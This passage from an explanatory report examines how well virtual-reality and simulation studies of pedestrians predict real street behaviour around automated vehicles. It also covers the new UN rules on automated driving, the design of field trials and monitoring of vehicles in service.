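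Schmidt and colleagues also showed participants in advance that if they touched the car, they would hear a sound and return at once to a waiting area. This was meant to stop people from causing collisions out of curiosity, and it may well do that, since they already know the result. But it is a weak deterrent, because people also returned to the waiting area after a successful crossing, so the only added consequence of a collision was the sound.

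Penalties seem to deter people more than simulated danger alone. After their first test, Pappas and colleagues added a score, a time limit and a rule that the game ended when a car hit the player. Four new players avoided the cars and either obeyed the lights or planned their crossings. The researchers considered this behavior more realistic, but still not quite natural. They could not tell which change mattered because they made all three at once and tested different people.

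A later test with the same rules was less encouraging. Six of the seven players whose answers the researchers analysed said they had been careless when every car stopped for pedestrians. Five said so when some cars did not stop, and three said so when a green light also marked the automated cars. Being careless makes sense when every car stops, but the threat of losing the game did not make these players treat the street as real.

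Penalties also affect how much risk players will take to save time, which may differ from what they would accept on a real street. In the coin game, players lost one point for a five-second wait and 40 for a collision, so a player who cared only about points should have accepted a collision risk of up to 1 in 40 to save five seconds. Raising the penalty to 4,000 points would reduce that to 1 in 4,000. A team could adjust the penalty until people accepted the same gaps in traffic as on a real street, but the match might not hold with faster cars or different participants. Players would also still be protecting a score, and might behave in ways that people protecting their lives would not.

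Measuring people's physical responses could show whether a virtual car alarms them. Qi and Menozzi relied on people's own stress ratings and recommend also measuring heart-rate variability, skin conductance and the stress hormone cortisol. But walking also affects heart rate, and fear of walking into an unseen wall could produce the same signals as fear of a car. Researchers would therefore need to compare each person's responses when making the same movements with and without traffic. Even a clear alarm response would not show that alarm made the person choose a longer gap in traffic.

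When a headset shows virtual cars on a real street, people can see the actual ground and any obstacles, so they have less reason to fear walking into something. But the cars are still harmless, and the headset still blurs distant objects, which may be why people accepted fewer gaps between cars when Maruhn tried this on a test track. The method also needs a closed road, because on an open one a real car could arrive while the person was watching a virtual one.

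Tran and Parker propose hiding the purpose of the test. Participants could find their way through a virtual city and meet automated vehicles as they went. This would give them a reason to cross and make them less aware that someone was judging how they crossed. It is a good way to reduce the wish to please, but participants would still know that the cars are harmless.

### Separating perception from awareness of safety

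To find out whether that knowledge matters, researchers need to change it while keeping the picture the same. They could do this on a closed test track with a headset that shows live video from its own cameras. Each participant would judge the same range of gaps in three conditions, in random order. They would step forward when they would cross but stop short of the lane, so the task would be the same each time and no car could reach them. The critical gaps below are invented:

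| What the participant sees | View | Is the car real? | Critical gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real car | Direct | Yes | 4.5 s |
| A real car | Headset cameras | Yes | 5.1 s |
| A virtual car added to the camera picture | Headset cameras | No, and the participant knows it | 4.8 s |

Seeing a real car through the headset rather than directly changes perception and lengthens the critical gap by 0.6 s. Replacing that car with a virtual one in the same picture shortens the gap by 0.3 s, because people know the virtual car is harmless. A team that compared only the real car in direct view with the virtual car would find the gap 0.3 s longer with the virtual car and conclude that people were more careful in virtual reality, even though knowing they were safe had made them bolder.

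The virtual car would have to look and sound like the real one does through the headset. The team could check this by showing both to a separate group without saying which was which. If that group guessed correctly about half the time, the match would be good enough.

The experiment would also need more participants than most of the experiments described here. If the effect of knowing the car was virtual varied between people with a standard deviation of 1 s, the team would need about 90 participants for an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.3 s. That is five times as many as took part at the crosswalk in Alcalá.

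Participants would still trust the researchers to keep them safe from the real car, so the experiment would compare a little danger with none. If people still accepted shorter gaps with the virtual car, that would be good evidence that they are less cautious when the danger is not real. If they did not, they might still be less careful in a headset than on an ordinary street.

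## What does a pass in simulation leave unproved, and what must a field trial add?

A vehicle that passes in simulation has coped with the pedestrians and conditions its testers chose. The result doesn't establish its collision rate on a street, because the testers also chose how often each hazard occurred. A field trial of ordinary size can't measure that rate either. By the 3/n rule, even 3,000 crossings without a collision are compatible with a risk of 1 in 1,000 per crossing. But a field trial can check the figures engineers use to estimate the rate, such as how often people step out in front of the car and how far away the car detects them.

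### What the simulator leaves out

Only a trial with real sensors can show how well they detect real bodies in real weather. Better rendering helps, but it can rule out human participants, because a person in a headset needs the simulation to run in real time. The simulation company rFpro traces rays of light to reproduce reflections, shadows and motion blur, and Autonomous Vehicle International reports that this requires a move away from real-time simulation.

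Testers also cannot script a hazard that nobody has thought of. Guidance from the University of York separates known from unknown triggering conditions, circumstances that can lead a system into unsafe behaviour. Simulation can show that a vehicle copes with known conditions, but it is less useful as evidence that the vehicle will cope with unknown ones. The guidance concludes that some tests with a real vehicle will always be necessary, both on a track and on the open road.

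Older people rarely appear in the experiments. Nobody in the Leeds study of misleading lights was over 35, and the participants who saw "Walk" on the wrong car were 20 to 28. Yet people aged 60 and over made up about 20% of the victims of car crashes in Germany in 2019, according to *Evaluation of an assistance system supporting older pedestrians’ road crossing*. Their risk of dying was three times that of younger victims because they are more fragile, so a collision that a simulator records as minor could kill them. Official figures attribute 78% of accidents involving older pedestrians to the pedestrians themselves, and more than half to a lack of attention to traffic. Testing a vehicle only with alert young adults leaves out much of this behaviour.

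A field trial includes only the people who use the street where it is held. A university campus in August has few frail residents or children walking to school, so a trial there can leave out the same groups as the laboratory did.

A headset session is also too short to show how a neighbourhood adapts. If people learn over several months that the driverless car always gives way, they may start to step into shorter gaps. Suppose their critical gap falls from 5.1 to 4.5 s. With the logistic formula and an invented steepness of 1.5 per second, the share of people who would step into a 3 s gap rises from 4% to nearly 10%. A one-month trial would miss most of that change. To detect it, a team could film the same crossing after one, three and six months. They could also film a similar crossing that the vehicle does not use, to check whether people's habits changed for another reason.

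### When participants are too bold or too cautious

The consequences of an error in how participants behave in simulation depend on its direction. Angulo and colleagues' comparison of a virtual crosswalk with a real one gave critical gaps of 7 s in the headset and 5.12 s on the street. At 50 km/h, those gaps put the car 97 m and 71 m from the crossing. A vehicle tuned to the headset figure would be unprepared for people who stepped out when it was closer than that figure implied.

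The logistic formula, with the same invented steepness, shows how often this would happen:

| Gap | Car's distance at 50 km/h | Would step out, according to the headset | Would step out on the street |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 s | 97 m | 50% | 94% |
| 5.12 s | 71 m | 6% | 50% |
| 4 s | 56 m | 1% | 16% |
| 3 s | 42 m | 0.25% | 4% |

At 71 m the surprise is usually harmless, because someone who takes 2.5 s to cross the lane would be clear 2.6 s before the car arrived, even if it never slowed. With a 3 s gap, the same person would be clear only half a second before the car arrived. The car can stop in the remaining 42 m by braking at 2.3 m/s² if it starts at once. If its software takes 2 s to recognise that the person is not going to wait, the car must brake at 6.9 m/s², which is an emergency stop.

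Over-cautious participants can also hide this problem from the researchers. In 300 encounters with a 3 s gap, the street figures predict that 12 people will step out, while the headset figures predict fewer than one. Researchers using the headset would have almost an even chance of seeing nobody step out, and might conclude that the vehicle and its display cause no conflicts.

Participants who are bolder than real pedestrians give the vehicle a harder test. If their critical gap were 4 s, 18% of them would step into a 3 s gap. A vehicle that coped with them should cope more easily on the street. However, they would distort estimates of how much a display helps. If a "not stopping" light halved the odds that someone steps out, it would keep 82 in every 1,000 of the bold participants off the road, but only about 20 in every 1,000 people on the street. The headset study would measure the relative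 effect correctly but overstate, by a factor of four, the number of dangerous crossings prevented.

A vehicle tuned to bold participants may also brake for people who were going to wait. This would cause delays, and residents could learn that anyone can stop the car by approaching the kerb. They might then become as bold as the participants were.

A field trial should therefore establish the direction of the error early. It can do this long before there are enough crossings to support any conclusion about collisions. A few hundred filmed decisions, covering both refused and accepted gaps, would be enough to distinguish a critical gap of 5 s from one of 7 s.

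### What the United Nations rules require

Regulators have begun to set conditions for using simulation as evidence. On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, adopted rules for automated driving systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules have two versions, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26, because the countries involved belong to two different treaties.

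Under both, a manufacturer must present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft of the global technical regulation, explains that the manufacturer must also describe the vehicle's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is meant to drive, including road type, weather, lighting and other road users. The draft required that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision", but set no numerical performance limits. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gives the general standard as performance at least as good as a competent human driver's.

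The rules therefore contain no single pass-or-fail crossing test. According to the session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods.

Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the paragraphs of Regulation 185 that deal with testing. The manufacturer has to explain how it found and selected its test scenarios, and must include three kinds of situation. At a crossing, they could look like this:

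| Situation | What the regulation means by it | Example at a crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Ordinary driving without a fault or an emergency | Someone waits at the kerb and crosses once the car has stopped |
| Critical | The vehicle must act promptly to avoid a crash or reduce its severity | A child runs out from behind a van |
| Failure | A fault affects the system's ability to drive | The lidar stops working while someone is crossing |

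The manufacturer must also state how it measures coverage (how much of the operational design domain its scenarios represent) and set a target for it. Assessors then check whether "the combined coverage of the testing results from all pillars", which are virtual, track and real-world testing, supports the safety case. For example, a manufacturer could test hundreds of variations of the running child in software, repeat a few with a dummy on a track, and use road trials to check how people behave at ordinary crossings.

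Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, interprets the regulation as meaning that miles driven are not evidence. Miles alone are weak evidence if nobody crossed in front of the car, but coverage can't completely replace them. It shows how many of the listed situations the manufacturer tested, not how often each occurs or whether the list is complete. The manufacturer could test every listed situation and still miss one that causes a serious injury.

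The simulator also has to be credible. Sidley explains that, under the draft, manufacturers must understand the limits of their simulation tools well enough for others to rely on the results. Authorities would judge whether the test environment was suitable, and could ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests. A proposed European Commission explanation of one paragraph, from April 2026 and summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would let assessors run confirmatory tests virtually, within the scope and capability of the simulation tools. If an assessor repeated a crossing in the manufacturer's simulator with the same software pedestrian, the test would repeat any mistake in that pedestrian's behaviour.

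### When the rules take effect

Reports differ on when the regulation will enter into force. UN News and Connected Automated Driving both expected this about a month after the June vote. François Guichard, secretary of the working party behind the proposal, gave January 2027 in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

The formal notice supports the January date. The United Nations (2026) notified the countries in the 1958 vehicle agreement of draft Regulation 185 on 30 July 2026. Unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, the regulation will be adopted and enter into force at the end of that period, on about 30 January 2027. CTV News puts the number of parties to the agreement at 62, so blocking the regulation would take 13 objections. This is unlikely, because more than half of the parties voted in June, all in favour. The one-month figure may have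 come from confusing the entry into force with the notice, which went out five weeks after the vote.

Global Technical Regulation 26 has no common starting date. It falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, Canada and China. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, a vote of the forum formally establishes such a regulation. Each country is then expected to start its own process to adopt all or part of it, and must explain in writing if it decides it cannot. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the text into its own law.

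The difference matters for pedestrians because the 1958 agreement includes mutual recognition. CTV News reports that countries applying it can sell each other's automated vehicles without further controls. If one country's authority accepted a simulation with unrealistic pedestrians, the vehicle could reach another country's streets without a second check. Pedestrians in the two countries may also accept different gaps in traffic when crossing. The regulation offers some protection because the evidence has to cover foreseeable conditions where the vehicle is meant to operate.

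Manufacturers will probably have to start before the official guidance is final. A draft covers how to judge the credibility of simulation, but GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists it for possible adoption in March 2027.

### ISO/PAS 34506 and the realism of people

Highways News reports that ISO/PAS 34506:2026, the November 2026 standard on trusted simulation, can support the evidence for Regulation 185 but does not replace the regulation's requirements. The standard assesses how a simulator performs, how its developers built it, and how a team uses it.

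For a crossing test, the level for performance might include whether the simulated car brakes over the same distance as the real one, and the level for development might include whether the developers checked each new version against measurements. The level for use matters most for human behaviour, because a simulator can suit one purpose and not another. For instance, CARLA's standard walker may suit a test of a radio warning but not a test of whether people hesitate.

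Neither the three levels nor the paragraphs of Regulation 185 that Foretellix quotes mention whether simulated people behave realistically, though a general demand for credible simulation could include this. If a manufacturer's safety case depends on pedestrians waiting when the car is 97 m away, an authority could reasonably ask for evidence that they do. But another authority might accept a simulator because its cameras and brakes match the real ones, without asking what the pedestrians' behaviour is based on.

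The European Transport Safety Council objected to a similar omission in a draft EU rule on approving automated vehicles. The draft's tests dealt mainly with other vehicles, and the council thought the draft didn't sufficiently cover encounters with pedestrians and cyclists in towns, where it allowed the vehicles to drive.

An authority could ask for the virtual pedestrians to be compared with people filmed on a street in the intended area. The comparison would cover three things: which gaps in traffic they accept or refuse, how promptly they set off, and how they react when the car does something unexpected. Evidence for the third is the hardest to obtain because film of a car driving predictably contains few examples.

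### From a virtual street to a quiet real one

The Berlin researchers who quoted the German accident figures tested a device for older pedestrians first in virtual reality and then outdoors. Mounted on a walking frame, it detects the kerb with a webcam and an infrared sensor, then vibrates cuffs on the person's upper arms to remind them to stop and look for traffic. It warns them about the street rather than a particular car because the researchers did not yet consider it possible to detect approaching cars reliably.

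| | Virtual street | Real street |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 23, aged 65 to 83 | 26, aged 65 to 85 |
| Traffic | Cars at 28 km/h in half of the trials | Light traffic on a route with 13 crossings |
| Kerb detection | Simulated, never failed | Working prototype, detected 92.2% of kerbs |
| Head turns with the device | 22% more | 8% more, possibly by chance |
| Stopping at the kerb | 2.2 times in 18 trials, up from 1.6, possibly by chance | Almost never; no change in how long people took to approach the kerb |
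| Participants' opinion | 70% agreed that it makes traffic safer | 30% found it helpful, and more than half irrelevant |

The results for head turns went in the same direction in virtual reality and on a real street, but the device seemed considerably more useful in the headset. The researchers suggest that people in virtual reality had the chance to reflect on what they were doing, whereas on a street they followed long-standing habits. They also point out that the laboratory floor was flat, so participants did not have to watch for things to trip over. Participants behaved more safely in the virtual street than outdoors, the opposite of what the researchers had expected from earlier studies.

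The prototype also did worse outdoors than in earlier laboratory tests, with the share of kerbs it missed rising from 1.2% to 7.8%. On a route with 13 crossings, that is about one missed kerb per walk instead of one in every six walks. Trees, people and other things that were not in its training data also set off false alarms. The virtual trials could not have revealed these errors, since the simulated device always worked.

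Outdoors, the researchers also learned things unrelated to the device. At unmarked crossings, people looked for traffic less before stepping off the kerb than once they were in the road. They looked mainly to the left from the pavement and mainly to the right from the road. In Germany, traffic in the far lane comes from the right, so pedestrians might not see an external display on a car in that lane until they were already in the road, even if participants in a single-lane headset study had noticed it every time.

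After the field test, the team had realistic error rates for the device and could have learned more by going back to the laboratory. They could have simulated a device that missed 8% of kerbs and gave some false alarms, to see whether people who had come to rely on the vibration still looked for traffic when it failed. This would be too dangerous to test on a busy road.

### Supervised sites and hidden drivers

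A vehicle can also meet real people at a site where researchers supervise every encounter. In July and August 2026, teams from the technical universities of Chemnitz and Berlin tested an automated shuttle this way on a campus in Chemnitz. idw's *How Should Automated Vehicles Interact with Pedestrians?* (2026) gives their first results.

In one study, participants met the shuttle at different speeds while it appeared to be automated, manually driven or remote-controlled. They generally found the encounters safe and comfortable, though slightly less so at higher speeds, and the mode of operation made no significant difference. In the British headset study, by contrast, people felt less at risk when the driver of an automated car looked attentive. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because how attentive a driver looks is different from how the vehicle is operated. But they suggest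 that a team should test outdoors whether the absence of a driver matters to pedestrians before designing a display to compensate for it.

In the other study, the researchers varied how the shuttle braked and how far from the participant it stopped. Preliminary analysis indicates that both substantially affected how people experienced the encounter. The team could test relative validity by repeating the same braking patterns in a headset study and checking whether participants ranked them in the same order.

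Neither study shows how people behave when they meet the shuttle unexpectedly, because the participants knew they were in a study, and those in the first study were asked about the crossing they intended to make. Summer weather is also favorable for cameras.

Hiding the driver in a car-seat costume removes the first of these limits. People on an ordinary street see what looks like an empty car and react without knowing that anyone is watching. The driver can follow a planned speed and braking pattern, and abandon it if someone steps out. The team can also compare these reactions with how people behave when the same car has a visible driver.

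A trial in which a hidden human drives an apparently driverless car does not test the car's sensors or software. The pedestrians have not agreed to take part, so the driver must always give way in good time. Researchers could learn how close pedestrians let the car come before they step out, but not what they do when it fails to slow down.

### What to measure, and when to stop

A field trial tests the simulation only if the team writes down the simulation's predictions beforehand. Otherwise it is easy to find an explanation for whatever happens. The most useful predictions are about frequent events, because a few weeks on a street will produce enough of them:

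| Prediction from the simulation | What to measure on the street | Possible cause of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Critical gap at each speed | Gaps people accept and refuse, and the car's speed | Participants were too bold or too cautious |
| Safety margin | Time between the person clearing the car's path and the car arriving | Participants walked or set off differently in the headset |
| Effect of the display | Crossings with the display on and off, in random order, with the car always giving way | People notice or trust the display only in a headset |
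| Distance at which the car detects a person | The same distance, by clothing, light and weather | The rendering was too easy for the sensors |
| Delay and loss of radio messages | Times of sending and receipt | The simulated link was too reliable |
| Hard braking per 1,000 encounters | The same count | The software pedestrians stepped out too rarely or too often |

The team also needs to decide in advance what would make it stop the trial. Some events should end it immediately, even if they happen only once. These include any contact with a pedestrian, the safety operator having to brake for someone the vehicle had not detected, and the operator failing to keep watching the road, as happened in Tempe.

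For less serious events, such as hard braking, a threshold can separate bad luck from a wrong prediction. If the simulation predicts one hard stop per 1,000 encounters, the team could pause when it reaches these totals:

| Encounters so far | Hard stops predicted | Pause at | Chance of reaching this total if the prediction is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 4 | 1.9% |
| 3,000 | 3 | 8 | 1.2% |
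| 10,000 | 10 | 18 | 1.4% |

If hard stops occur independently, as the calculation assumes, the chance of a false alarm at one of the three checks is below 5%. If the true rate were five times the prediction, the team would have a 73% chance of pausing at the first check. If it were twice the prediction, the chance would be 14% at the first check and about 70% at the last. A short trial can therefore reveal a large error in the simulation's prediction, but it would probably miss a moderate one.

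Operator interventions complicate the count because nobody sees what the vehicle would have done. The team can replay the encounter in simulation without the intervention, much as Uber's engineers recreated the Tempe crash. But the real person may have stepped back because the car braked, so the engineers have to decide what that person would have done if it hadn't. That decision relies on the pedestrian model that the trial was supposed to check.

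### What only vehicles in service can show

Even a careful field trial is unlikely to include the rarest events. CTV News cites an estimate by the International Energy Agency that private robotaxi fleets in China and the United States reached 8,000 vehicles in 2025, in more than two dozen cities. If each vehicle met 50 pedestrians a day (an invented figure), the fleets would have 400,000 encounters a day. An event that occurs once in 10 million encounters would then happen about every 25 days, but a trial with 30,000 encounters would have only a 0.3% chance of including it. The agency forecasts at least 700,000 robotaxis by 2035, and with that many, the event would happen three or four times a day at the same rate of encounters per vehicle.

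This is a strong reason to treat approval as part of the testing, not the end of it. The FIA, the international motoring federation, similarly regards the UN rules as a beginning and not a "definitive validation" of the technology in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026). Under the draft that Sidley analysed, manufacturers must investigate safety-relevant events in service, report them to the authorities and update their list of hazards. The vehicles must also record data that investigators can retrieve.

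Collision reports are not enough on their own. In 2026, NHTSA sought approval to extend its incident-reporting requirements for automated vehicles by three years, in a form focused on safety-critical information. Such reports can show that a vehicle hit someone and how, but to calculate a risk per crossing, researchers also need to know how many people crossed safely in front of these vehicles. To compare that risk with the risk from human drivers, they need data on human drivers from similar streets at similar times, because a fleet that avoids schools or heavy rain has easier encounters with pedestrians.

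Injury figures depend on who was hit as well as on how the car drove. A fleet that moves into a district with many older residents could injure people more seriously even if its collision rate and impact speeds stayed the same. Researchers should therefore record the impact speed and the injured person's age along with each injury.

Near misses are more common than injuries and can give earlier warning. If a fleet's records show people clearing a vehicle's path with less than a second to spare more often than the simulation predicted, engineers can correct the pedestrian model before anyone is hurt. They can also rebuild these encounters in the simulator and test the next version of the software on them, but a pass then shows only that they have fixed a known problem.
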